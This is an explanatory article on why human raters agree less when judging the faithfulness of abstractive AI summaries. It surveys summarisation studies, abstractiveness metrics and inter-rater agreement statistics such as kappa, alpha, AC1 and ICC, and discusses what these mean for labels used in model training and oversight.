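# Low human agreement on abstractive outputs and what it means for oversight labels

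## What a rater does when checking an output against its source

In faithfulness checking, a person called a rater decides whether a source document supports what an AI model has written from it, such as a summary of a news article or a long meeting, or an answer to a question about a contract. The rater reads the output next to the source and records a verdict. This verdict is an oversight label, a stored judgement of an AI output that developers use to train, test or monitor a model. Raters agree less often when the model has reworded the source or drawn inferences from it than when it has copied the text, and how far to trust the labels depends on why agreement is lower in those cases.

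An extractive output copies its source, while an abstractive output rewords the source, combines parts of it, or states something inferred from it. Many outputs do both.

An output is faithful if the given source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of a detail that is factual but not faithful. A BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning his party's nomination for mayor of London doesn't give the year of the election, but the journalist who wrote the one-sentence summary included it. The year, 2016, is correct, but nobody could confirm it from the article. If the article had contained a wrong vote count, a summary that copied it would have been faithful but not factual.

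Checking whether a summary is faithful to its source is a different task from checking whether it is true. Maynez and colleagues had raters do both. In the first task, raters compared a summary with its article and marked every stretch of text that the article did not support. In the second, they used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the marked summaries were true. The journalists' own summaries failed the first test 76.9% of the time, even though a failure required all three raters to mark the same word. The researchers presumed these summaries true and left them out of the second task. The best of the four models failed the first test 73.1% of the time, and only 7.8% of its summaries were unfaithful but true. So for model text of that period, unfaithful usually meant false as well, though the journalists' summaries show that it need not.

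Researchers use the terms "factuality" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, use "factuality" to mean consistency with the input, which is the same as faithfulness, while the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes "factuality hallucination" from "faithfulness hallucination". Researchers also disagree about whether adding true information that isn't in the source is a fault. Maynez and colleagues think it is acceptable if it improves the summary. Anyone comparing labels from two datasets should read the instructions the raters were given rather than rely on the column names.

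### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure of abstractiveness is the share of an output's word sequences that do not occur in the source. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, computed it for two collections of news summaries, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. The CNN/Daily Mail summaries are bullet-point highlights, and each XSum summary is the opening sentence of a BBC article. In the human-written summaries, 71% of three-word sequences and 12% of single words were new in CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 96% and 39% in XSum.

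Durmus and colleagues also assigned each summary sentence to the least abstractive category that fit. From least to most abstractive, the first category is a source sentence copied whole, and the second is a copied span, a continuous piece of one sentence. The third is deletion, which shortens "Capybara Joejoe who lives in Las Vegas has almost 60,000 followers on Instagram" to "Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers". The fourth is fusion, which joins pieces of two or more source sentences in their original order. Free rewording has no category of its own and shows up only as word sequences that don't appear in the source. How much a model copies depends heavily on its training data. One model trained on CNN/Daily Mail copied whole sentences 35% of the time and spans another 34%, while the same design trained on XSum did neither.

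Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, offer a continuous scale instead. Their procedure goes through the summary $S$ from left to right and, at each point, takes the longest run of words that also occurs in the article $A$. Call the set of these runs $F$ and the length of a run $|f|$. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f|^2$$

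Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in runs copied from the source. Density is the sum of the squared run lengths divided by the number of words in the summary, so one long run counts for more than several short ones with the same total length. A ten-word summary with copied runs of three and four words has coverage (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7 and density (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5.

Dreyer and colleagues combine several such counts into one score, MINT. Four of the measures are the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that occur in the source. The fifth is the longest series of shared words in the same order, gaps allowed, as a share of the output's length. They average the five with a harmonic mean (which stays close to the lowest value) and subtract the result from 1, so a higher score means less overlap with the source. Three summaries of an article about a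 panda cub's first public appearance scored 46.1%, 67.2% and 79.5%. The first two were correct, but the third described the cub's five-minute live-streamed debut as its birth.

A rater has to judge meaning, so a summary that departs from the source's wording is not necessarily unfaithful. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) classes a model's summary as a high hallucination risk when it is much more abstractive than the human one. Based on word overlap alone, one model was classed as high risk on 22 of 50 CNN/Daily Mail articles.

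A summary can mislead even when all its words are copied from the source. Durmus and colleagues open with a model's sentence claiming that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898", which joins two pieces of the article and presents her date of birth as her date of death. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, checked 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had built purely by copying and found problems of this kind in 30.3% of them. One summary joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to climb Everest. The 30.3% figure rests on a broad definition, and most of the cases were references or statements left incomplete, such as a "he" with nobody to refer to. Pronouns that referred to the wrong thing appeared in 3.9% of summaries, and false connections like the Everest one appeared in 1.1%.

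The opposite case, in which a model has reworded the text and anyone can check it, is much more common. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5 and other language models. They classed 61% as sentences in which every event and relation has an equivalent in the document, whatever the wording. They describe such paraphrases as straightforward to verify.

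### The work behind five judgements

Take this invented passage as the source:

> The Carnegie library on Harrow Street closed on 3 March after a burst pipe flooded its basement. The basement held about 4,000 books. Engineers repaired the pipe within a week, but the building will stay shut until inspectors have tested the wiring.

Each of the five outputs below requires the rater to add more than the previous one did when checking it against the passage. The middle column gives the share of the output's words that do not occur in the passage.

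| Output | New words | What the rater has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers repaired the pipe within a week. | 0% | Find the passage and compare the wording |
| Workers fixed the leak in seven days or less. | 89% | Find the passage and match a paraphrase |
| The flooded basement held about 4,000 books. | 0% | Find two facts and join them, after checking that both concern the same basement |
| The flood may have damaged the wiring. | 43% | Find the sentence about the inspectors and infer why the wiring needs a test |
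| A steel magnate paid for the building. | 57% | Know, or look up, that Andrew Carnegie's money built the Carnegie libraries |

The percentages don't predict how hard a sentence is to check. The sentence about the leak differs most from the source by word count, but it takes only a few seconds to check. The sentence about the books contains no new words, but if a model made the easy mistake of writing that the flood *ruined* about 4,000 books, a hurried rater might well miss it.

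Finding the passage is easy here because the source has only three sentences, but in a long document it can be most of the work. Ding and colleagues found that their raters spent more time locating the evidence than on anything else, and built a tool that highlights the sentences likely to contain it.

Careful raters can start to disagree about the wiring. The passage gives no reason for the inspection. A rater who asks whether the claim strictly follows may answer no, since inspectors might test any building that has been shut for a while. A rater who asks how a sensible reader would take the passage will probably answer yes. An instruction to "mark whether the source supports the output" gives neither rater a reason to change their answer.

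The steel magnate example is different because the answer depends on what the rater already knows. Ding and colleagues give a real example in which the source describes Jack Nicklaus as the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament. A rater who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket would consider the summary supported, but other raters would not. Ding and colleagues created a separate class for claims that follow from the document only with outside knowledge, and about 9% of their sentences fell into it. Whether the wiring sentence belongs there too depends on whether "water can damage wiring" counts as outside knowledge or as something every reader knows.

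### From a vote to a label

Suppose the wiring sentence goes to raters under the system that Dreyer and colleagues used. The raters work through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and have passed a test that 85% of applicants fail. Each sees one summary sentence in blue, with the rest of the summary in grey for context. Beside it are the nine source sentences that a program scored as closest in meaning to the blue one. Software has therefore already done most of the search for evidence, and if it left out the decisive sentence, the rater can't tell. Dreyer and colleagues found that the resulting rates correlated highly with those from professional raters who read whole articles. This is good evidence that averages over many summaries are reliable, but weaker evidence that any single label is.

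Three raters vote. Suppose two accept the wiring sentence and one rejects it. A program called MACE estimates how reliable each rater is, weights the votes accordingly, and returns one verdict, which here would probably be "consistent". That verdict becomes the reference label, which everyone who uses it later treats as correct, and it doesn't show that one rater disagreed.

A different rule could have produced the opposite label from the same kind of split. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) lists how benchmark builders turned the raw judgements in older datasets into yes-or-no labels. In FRANK, a summary counts as consistent if most raters found no error. In SummEval, where raters scored consistency from 1 to 5, it counts only if every rater gave a 5. A summary that only one of three raters marks down would therefore pass under FRANK's rule but fail under SummEval's. The AggreFact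 benchmark now includes both sets of labels.

The label can then be used in training. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues trained a classifier on their raters' faithfulness labels and used it to choose among summaries from four systems. Of the summaries it chose, 31.7% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system, but a classifier not trained on those labels reached 31.5%. A reward model also learns from human judgements to score outputs, but its scores are then used to train another model, which learns to produce whatever the raters marked as good.

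The label can also go into a test set for automatic judges, which are models that judge outputs in place of a person. Developers increasingly use these judges and commonly rank them by how well their verdicts match the human labels. The test set records the wiring sentence as a 1, meaning supported, so a judge that marks it unsupported loses a point, even if its reasoning is the same as the dissenting rater's.

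Reliable labels matter more when an output is too long or too technical for a rater to check at all. Scalable oversight methods help people supervise outputs they could not reliably judge unaided. In some proposals, one model criticises another's work and a human reads the criticism; in others, two models argue opposite sides to a human judge. To test whether the help works, researchers usually need items whose correct labels they already have, so that they can count how often the assisted person is right. If those labels are unreliable, researchers may misjudge how well the method works.

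All of this assumes that each item has one correct label, which raters recover with some noise, though developers seldom state this assumption. Let $y$ be the correct label, and suppose each rater independently reports $y$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the opposite with probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a single rater is right 80% of the time, a majority of three about 90%, and a majority of five about 94%. Under this assumption, developers can correct for disagreement by paying for more raters, and discarding the minority vote does no harm.

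For the sentence about the leak, the assumption that raters make independent errors about a true label $y$ is surely close to true. It fits the ruined books less well, because hurried raters are prone to the same mistake, so their errors are not independent. For the wiring, there may be no $y$ to recover until somebody decides what "supports" means. Without that decision, a hundred more raters would only give a more precise estimate of how people divide.

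## How far agreement falls as outputs move away from the source

The claim that raters agree less about abstractive text goes back to a 2020 experiment by Durmus and colleagues. They had crowd workers judge sentences from four summarizers trained on CNN/DailyMail and three trained on the more abstractive XSum. They left out every sentence that copied a source sentence or a continuous piece of one, because such sentences are very likely to be faithful.

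In a pilot, workers often disagreed about sentences that made no sense, such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday", so the researchers split the job into two steps. For each summarizer, five workers first judged whether each of 1,000 sentences was meaningful, without looking at the article. The researchers drew a random 200 from the sentences that at least four of the five accepted. Workers then compared these with the article and voted "faithful" or "unfaithful".

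| Trained on | Summarizer | "Faithful" votes | Majority fraction | New three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | PGC | 70.1% | 77.3% | 13.4% |
| CNN/DailyMail | FastRL | 68.3% | 77.5% | 49.7% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BottomUp | 64.2% | 76.0% | 42.4% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BertSum | 95.0% | 95.1% | 39.2% |
| XSum | PGC | 40.3% | 71.6% | 97.1% |
| XSum | TConv | 39.0% | 69.9% | 98.8% |
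| XSum | BertSum | 60.5% | 70.0% | 97.6% |

The majority fraction is the share of a sentence's raters who chose its most common label, averaged over the sentences. With five raters and two labels it cannot fall below 60%, so the XSum figures of 70 to 72% are near the bottom of the possible range. Durmus and colleagues interpreted the drop as a sign that people find errors harder to catch in more abstractive text.

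The table fits that reading only when the two datasets are compared with each other. Within CNN/DailyMail, half of the three-word sequences in FastRL's sentences are new, against 13% in PGC's, yet raters agreed equally often about both. BertSum's sentences are about as abstractive as BottomUp's, but agreement about BertSum's is 19 points higher. BertSum stands out because raters hardly ever found fault with it.

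### What else changes between the two datasets

That link between fault-finding and agreement is partly arithmetic. Let $p_i$ be the share of raters who call sentence $i$ faithful, and $\bar p$ the average of these shares over a summarizer's $n$ sentences, which is the "faithful" column of the table. The majority on sentence $i$ makes up whichever is larger, $p_i$ or $1-p_i$, and so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i)\;\ge\;\max(\bar p,\,1-\bar p).$$

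If 95% of all votes are "faithful", the majority fraction must be at least 95%, even if the raters are careless. BertSum's 95.1% on CNN/DailyMail is almost exactly this minimum. The minimum averages 74% for the four CNN/DailyMail summarizers and 60% for the three XSum ones, a gap of 14 points. The measured majority fractions differ by only 11 points (81.5% against 70.5%), so the difference in error rates could account for the whole drop. Raters may still have been less reliable on XSum, but we can't tell from these percentages.

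Agreement was also lower for XSum in the first stage of the experiment, where workers judged whether a sentence made sense without seeing the article. The share of workers who voted with the majority ranged from 88 to 98% for CNN/DailyMail and from 81 to 92% for XSum. Some of the XSum summarizers wrote worse sentences. The four-out-of-five rule removed the most garbled ones before the faithfulness votes, but it kept sentences that one worker in five had found meaningless.

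Durmus and colleagues also found more contradictions of the article among the CNN/DailyMail summarizers and more invented content among the XSum ones. In one CNN/DailyMail example, the article names Ross Wallace and Steven Reid as players who could return for a match, but the summary names Dean Marney and Steven Reid. A rater who finds the right sentence can see the mistake at once. An invented detail has no matching sentence, so the rater has to search the whole article to be sure nothing supports it.

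Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, measured how large these differences are. Their raters sorted the errors in 2,250 summaries from the same two datasets into seven types. On XSum, 92% of the summaries contained an error, compared with 43% on CNN/DailyMail. The most common XSum errors were statements with no basis in the article and wrong names or attributes. On CNN/DailyMail, they were wrong names or attributes and pronouns with a wrong or missing referent. Summary length also affects the comparison, because XSum summaries have only one sentence and so can't contain errors in how sentences connect, while CNN/DailyMail summaries have about three.

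Raters may also disagree on XSum for a reason that has little to do with rewording. The summary is the article's own opening sentence, which is removed from the text raters see, so they can't check facts that appear only there. Wang, Cho and Lewis noticed in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) that first names often disappeared in this way, which made it especially hard for people to tell when a summarizer had made a mistake. They put the opening sentence back before collecting labels, and Dreyer and colleagues later did the same. Without that sentence, a rater who knows the person's first name, or guesses that the summary has it right, may accept a sentence that a stricter rater rejects, even if every other word came straight from the article.

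Pagnoni and colleagues report a majority fraction of 91% across both datasets, well above the average of 77% for Durmus and colleagues' seven summarizers. Most of the conditions in their study favoured higher agreement. Roughly four in five of their 4,942 sentences came from CNN/DailyMail, where one of the summarizers often copies whole sentences. Workers had to score above 85% on a qualification test, and the researchers kept testing them with planted errors. Using three raters per sentence, rather than the five Durmus and colleagues describe, also raises the lowest possible majority fraction from 60% to 67%.

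### Comparisons that allow for chance

Chance-corrected measures, such as Krippendorff's alpha and the various kappas, avoid part of this problem. They compare the raters' actual agreement with the agreement expected if each rater had assigned labels independently at the overall rates. A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Two groups of researchers have published alphas for both datasets, but they differ on which dataset has the higher agreement.

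Wang and colleagues support the original finding. Three workers judged each summary sentence by sentence, with the entire article beside it, and alpha was 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 on XSum. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the CNN/DailyMail summaries came from BottomUp and the XSum summaries from BART, a newer and stronger model. The instructions also told workers to mark any copied sentence as consistent. Durmus and colleagues found that about a quarter of BottomUp's sentences on CNN/DailyMail are copies of a source sentence or part of one. Workers who followed the instructions would agree on those sentences whatever their own standard of support was, and there are almost no such sentences on XSum.

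In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021), Tang, Fabbri and colleagues removed the first of these differences by running the same four summarizers on both datasets. They took 100 articles from each dataset and had three workers judge all four summaries of each article, using four answer formats.

| How workers answered | Alpha, CNN/DailyMail | Alpha, XSum |
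|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Choose the most and least consistent of four summaries | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Choose the most and least consistent, and rate the difference | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Agreement was higher on XSum every time. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the wider spread in quality among the XSum summaries, which ranged from good to plainly wrong. Most CNN/DailyMail summaries received a 4 or a 5, so there was little difference for workers to detect.

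In the same experiment, the result depends on how agreement is measured. On the five-point scale, workers gave differing scores to 92% of the XSum summaries and 88% of the CNN/DailyMail ones, so by this raw count agreement was slightly worse on XSum, as in the original finding. But when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, two workers will often match by chance, and alpha discounts such matches.

Neither result settles whether abstractive wording lowers agreement. Tang and colleagues' comparison is fairer because the summarizers are the same, but all of its alphas are low, and a score for a whole summary is vaguer than a yes or no for a sentence. Some of the noise came from individual workers' inconsistency. When 43 of them repeated their scoring a week later, their scores on the five-point scale changed by 0.92 on average. Even so, the more abstractive dataset had higher agreement under all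 four methods, which would be strange if abstractive wording reliably made raters disagree.

### Changing the wording and keeping the articles

A better test would vary the wording while holding the articles and the summarizer fixed. Dreyer and colleagues built the tool for it. A summarizer produces text word by word, preferring continuations to which it assigns a high probability. Dreyer and colleagues multiply that probability by a penalty for each run of words $f$ that the output copies from the source:

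$$\lambda_h(|f|) = 2^{-|f|^2/h^2}$$

Here $|f|$ is the length of the run, and $h$ is the length at which the penalty halves the probability. If $h$ is 4, copying four words in a row halves the probability, and copying eight cuts it to a sixteenth. A smaller $h$ therefore discourages copying more strongly, while inverting the penalty rewards copying. The researchers applied several strengths of penalty and reward to four versions of BART. One was trained on CNN/DailyMail, one on XSum, and two on Multi-News, a collection of summaries that each cover several articles. That gave 17 settings with 600 summaries each, or 10,200 in all, and three workers judged one sentence from each summary.

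Faithfulness fell as the summaries copied less from their sources. A higher MINT score means less overlap with the source. For the CNN/DailyMail version, the share of faithful sentences fell from 94.8% to 76.7% as the MINT score rose from 10% to 71%. For the XSum version, it fell from 53.7% to 40.7% as the score rose from 56% to 88%.

The gap between the two versions matters more for the original finding. The CNN/DailyMail version was faithful 77% of the time at a MINT score of 71%, while the XSum version was faithful only 52% of the time at a similar score of 75%. Most of the journalists' summaries in XSum contain something that the article doesn't support, and a model trained on them can learn to add unsupported details. The two Multi-News versions showed a similar pattern. The researchers cut the input to 800 words for one and 500 for the other, so the 500-word version trained more often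 on summaries of text it had never seen, and it was less faithful across the range of MINT scores. Distance from the source is therefore only one possible cause when raters agree less about XSum summaries than about CNN/DailyMail ones, and training that rewards unsupported detail is another.

The experiment is less useful for measuring agreement than its design suggests. Dreyer and colleagues merged the three votes on each sentence into a single verdict and based their trend lines on those verdicts, so a 2–1 split counts the same as a unanimous vote. Their reliability checks concern averages. Across seven sets of 150 summaries, the workers' rates correlated with those of professional news editors at 0.88. The researchers also sent one set of 600 summaries to the workers twice, several weeks apart, and the share judged faithful was 91.2% one time and 92.0% the other. The 91.2% figure is identical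 to the published rate for the CNN/DailyMail version without any penalty, so the repeated set was probably one of the least abstractive and provides little evidence of how stable the labels are for the most abstractive summaries.

Dreyer and colleagues have released their judgements. If the release includes the individual votes, anyone could count the splits at each level of abstractiveness, but a plain majority fraction would mislead here too. If the votes matched the verdicts, that fraction would be at least 95% at the copying end of the CNN/DailyMail range and could be as low as 77% at the other end.

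In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) sorted training examples into four groups by how much each reference summary copied from its source, and trained a separate BART model on each group. They did this for Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, and for WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles. Three workers judged the models' summaries of 200 articles. On Gigaword, 72% of votes were "faithful" for the most abstractive model and 89% for the most extractive one. On WikiHow, the figures were 68% and 91%.

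The paper gives no agreement figures, but these are shares of votes, so the arithmetic above applies. The raters' majority fraction must be at least 89% for the most extractive Gigaword model and could be anywhere from 72% upwards for the most abstractive one. Both Ladhak and colleagues and Dreyer and colleagues give good evidence that summarizers of that period made more mistakes when they copied less, but neither experiment measures whether raters also became less able to recognise those mistakes.

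### Longer sources

The sources so far have all been news stories, headlines and how-to paragraphs. In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) used scientific papers and US government reports, which average more than 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three annotators checked each sentence of 408 summaries, which were 5 to 15 sentences long, using the error types from FRANK.

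The shared method makes these figures easier to compare with Pagnoni and colleagues' than most in this literature:

| | News articles (Pagnoni and colleagues) | Long documents (Koh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences judged | 4,942 | 4,190 |
| Raters per sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Majority fraction | 91% | 84% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The annotators also scored how many of the main ideas of the human-written summary each model's summary contained, and their alpha there was 0.59.

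The fall in kappa is small given how much longer these sources are than news stories. Three committed annotators may be able to find what they need in a long report if they take the time. Alternatively, raters who can't find the evidence against a sentence may let it pass, and if all three do this with the same sentence, they will agree on the wrong answer. Kappa is high in both cases. Distinguishing them would take sentences whose correct labels were already known, for instance by planting errors as Pagnoni and colleagues did. The result also can't isolate the effect of rewording, because Koh and colleagues pool scientific papers with government reports. They note that summaries of the scientific papers require more paraphrase, so separate kappas would have been informative.

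### When raters have the answer in front of them

The summarizers in these experiments all date from 2022 or earlier. Much newer models appear in HalluScoring 2026, a competition in which 13 teams built systems to detect false answers to questions in Arabic (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, *Halluscoring 2026*, 2026). To produce some of the labels, two annotators judged 14,059 answers from 17 language models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. For each question, they had a verified answer and the evidence for it. Cohen's kappa, computed separately for each model, ranged from 0.94 to 0.98.

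The models composed these answers rather than copying them from a source, and the annotators still agreed almost perfectly. So raters don't disagree just because a model chooses its own words.

One question asks what year the Syrian poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. A model answered 1945. According to the verified answer, he graduated from the University of Damascus, so an annotator can reject the model's answer in seconds. He did graduate in 1945, so an annotator who didn't have the verified answer and looked up only the date might well have accepted the model's answer.

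The instructions also required annotators to count a wrong answer as an ordinary error, not a hallucination, if it came with an admission of uncertainty such as "I don't know". Annotators could otherwise have disagreed about how to label these answers.

The questions were also chosen in a way that left them hard for models but made the answers easy to rate with the answer key. Alansari and Luqman (2026), who introduced this set of 827 questions in *HalluScore*, started with 1,500 and removed 347 that were duplicates, were ambiguous, asked for an opinion, or had conflicting answers in reliable sources. They dropped the law category, partly because laws differ between countries and annotators might have labelled the answers inconsistently. Then they discarded questions that tripped up no more than two of the 17 models and added 500 new ones of the kinds that had caused trouble.

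Raters can therefore reach a kappa of 0.94 once someone has removed most of the questions on which careful people differ, but raters who check ordinary summaries shouldn't be expected to match it. We also can't tell how much the answer key contributed, since the filtered questions, short factual answers and written rules would all raise agreement too. A second dataset in the competition supports the general picture. Its annotators had to check every claim in an answer, including dates and quotations in the supporting explanation, and kappa was 0.92 for whether the answer contained a hallucination. When they had to classify the hallucination, kappa fell to 0.86 for broad types and 0.80 for narrow ones.

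The older figures are a poor guide to summaries by current models in one respect, the link between rewording and error. In the systems that Durmus and colleagues tested, the two went together, so raters had good reason to suspect unfamiliar wording. Ding and colleagues' labels for GPT-5 and other recent models suggest that this link has weakened, since most of the sentences turned out to be paraphrases that anyone can verify. If so, the majority fraction should rise because there are fewer errors to vote on, as it did for BertSum. Chance-corrected agreement could fall at the same time, because the sentences that still divide raters would make up a larger share of those that any rater marks as unfaithful. To find out whether abstractive wording itself affects agreement, researchers would need one model to write several versions of each summary, with the same facts and the same planted errors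 at different distances from the source. They would also have to report the individual votes on every version.

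## Measuring reliability and reading the numbers

Suppose two of three raters accept a summary sentence and the third rejects it. The most common label has two of the three votes, so the majority fraction is 67%. Only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so pairwise agreement is 33%. Researchers call both figures "agreement", and a reader who mistakes one for the other can be off by tens of percentage points.

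In symbols, let $n$ raters judge each of $N$ items, and let $n_{ik}$ be the number who gave item $i$ the label $k$. The majority fraction $M$ and the pairwise agreement $A$ are

$$M=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{\max_k n_{ik}}{n}\qquad\qquad A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\frac{n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Pairwise agreement, like the majority fraction, has a minimum above zero. With two labels, at least two of any three raters must agree, so $A$ can't fall below 33%. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives a formula for the minimum with any number of raters; for five, it is 40%.

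### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement also depends on how common each label is. If two raters each accept 95% of sentences at random, they will agree about 90.5% of them. Most chance-corrected coefficients deal with this by asking how much of the possible agreement above chance the raters achieved:

$$\frac{A-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

Here $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and the coefficients differ in how they calculate it.

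Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both label every item. If rater 1 gives label $k$ to a share $p_{1k}$ of the items and rater 2 gives it to a share $p_{2k}$, then $A_e=\sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters, as long as every item has the same number of votes. It pools all the votes, so $p_k$ is the overall share of label $k$ and $A_e=\sum_k p_k^2$.

Cohen's kappa and the pooled version usually come out almost equal. In an example from Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), two raters agree on 70 of 100 items, although one uses the first label 30 times and the other 40 times. Cohen's kappa is 0.348 and the pooled version 0.341. When one rater is stricter than another, Cohen's kappa treats some of the resulting disagreement as expected by chance, which raises its score above the pooled one. Artstein and Poesio recommend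 the pooled version to anyone who measures agreement on a sample and then has other workers label the rest, because differences in strictness make those labels less reproducible.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two labels of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole dataset. For yes-or-no labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and alpha then nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. For scores from 1 to 5, researchers can use the squared difference, so the distance between 4 and 5 is 1 and the distance between 1 and 5 is 16. Different distances give different alphas for the same scores, so a paper that reports alpha for a rating scale should also say which distance it uses.

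Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for data in which one label is much more common than the rest. With $K$ labels, its chance term is

$$A_e=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

With two labels this is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pooled share of either label. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this value is at most 0.5. The chance term in Fleiss' kappa, however, is at least 0.5.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It divides the variance in the scores into a part due to real differences between items, a part due to some raters scoring higher than others overall, and a remainder:

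$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

This version measures absolute agreement, while another leaves out $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ and measures only consistency. If one rater scores four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the consistency version is 1.0 and the absolute version is 0.77. Dividing the last two variances by $k$ gives the reliability of an average over $k$ raters. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists six versions in common use, so a reader can learn little from "ICC = 0.8" unless the paper names the version.

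| Measure | Raters | Labels | Copes with missing votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Categories | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | Categories | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Categories, ranks or scores | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Categories | Yes |
| ICC | Two or more | Scores | Yes |

Alpha is common in crowd work because each worker usually sees only a few of the items. None of the five measures fits tasks where raters highlight unsupported stretches of text. For such tasks, James describes treating one rater's highlights as the answer key and scoring how well the other rater's highlights overlap with them.

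### Ninety per cent agreement, two kappas

Two raters check two batches of 100 sentences and disagree about ten sentences in each.

| | Both accept | Both reject | Only rater 1 accepts | Only rater 2 accepts | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Second batch | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |

In the first batch, each rater accepts half the sentences, so kappa's chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the second batch, each rater accepts 90%. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. AC1's chance term falls from 0.50 to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 rises from 0.80 to (0.90 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

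This is the prevalence problem, which Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, raised with researchers who label language data. Artstein and Poesio give an identity that makes the low kappa less mysterious. Let $\delta$ be the share of items that both raters give the rarer label, and let $\varepsilon$ be half the share on which they disagree. If the raters use each label equally often,

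$$\kappa=\frac{\delta}{\delta+\varepsilon}-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\delta-\varepsilon}$$

The first term is the share of one rater's rejections that the other rater also made. In the second batch, each rater rejected ten sentences but they agreed on only five, so the first term is 0.50. The second term subtracts 0.06. So when errors are rare, kappa mostly measures whether raters find the same errors.

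### The dispute over kappa and AC1

Defenders of AC1 say that kappa models chance agreement unrealistically. Its formula treats raters as if they might have guessed every label, even when most items are easy. Westover, Westover and Westover (2024), in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, describe the model behind AC1 as "occasional guessing", in which raters get every easy item right and toss a coin on each hard one.

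Both batches above fit this model exactly if each has 20 hard sentences and 80 easy ones. Two raters who toss coins on the hard sentences will on average put five in each of the four cells. The easy sentences split 40–40 in the first batch and are all faithful in the second. Under this model the raters are equally good on both batches, so it seems unfair that kappa nearly halves.

AC1 also gives the wrong score under its own model. The agreement due to guessing is 10% in both batches, so the true score is (0.90 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.89, but AC1 gives 0.80 and 0.88. Westover and colleagues trace the error to Gwet's rule for estimating how often raters guess. The two batches show that the size of the error depends on how the easy items divide between the labels, although Westover and colleagues say it doesn't. Their replacement uses the observed rate of disagreement as the chance term and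 gives 0.89 for both batches. However, it is a rescaling of raw agreement and doesn't account for how common each label is.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, criticize AC1 more directly. For two labels, $2p(1-p)$ is the rate at which independent raters would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which falls as the labels become more lopsided, making a high AC1 easier to reach. Two raters who each accept 90% of sentences at random would have an AC1 of 0.78. Vach and Gerke also work out the worst case, in which each rater rejects 10% of the items and they never reject the same one. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

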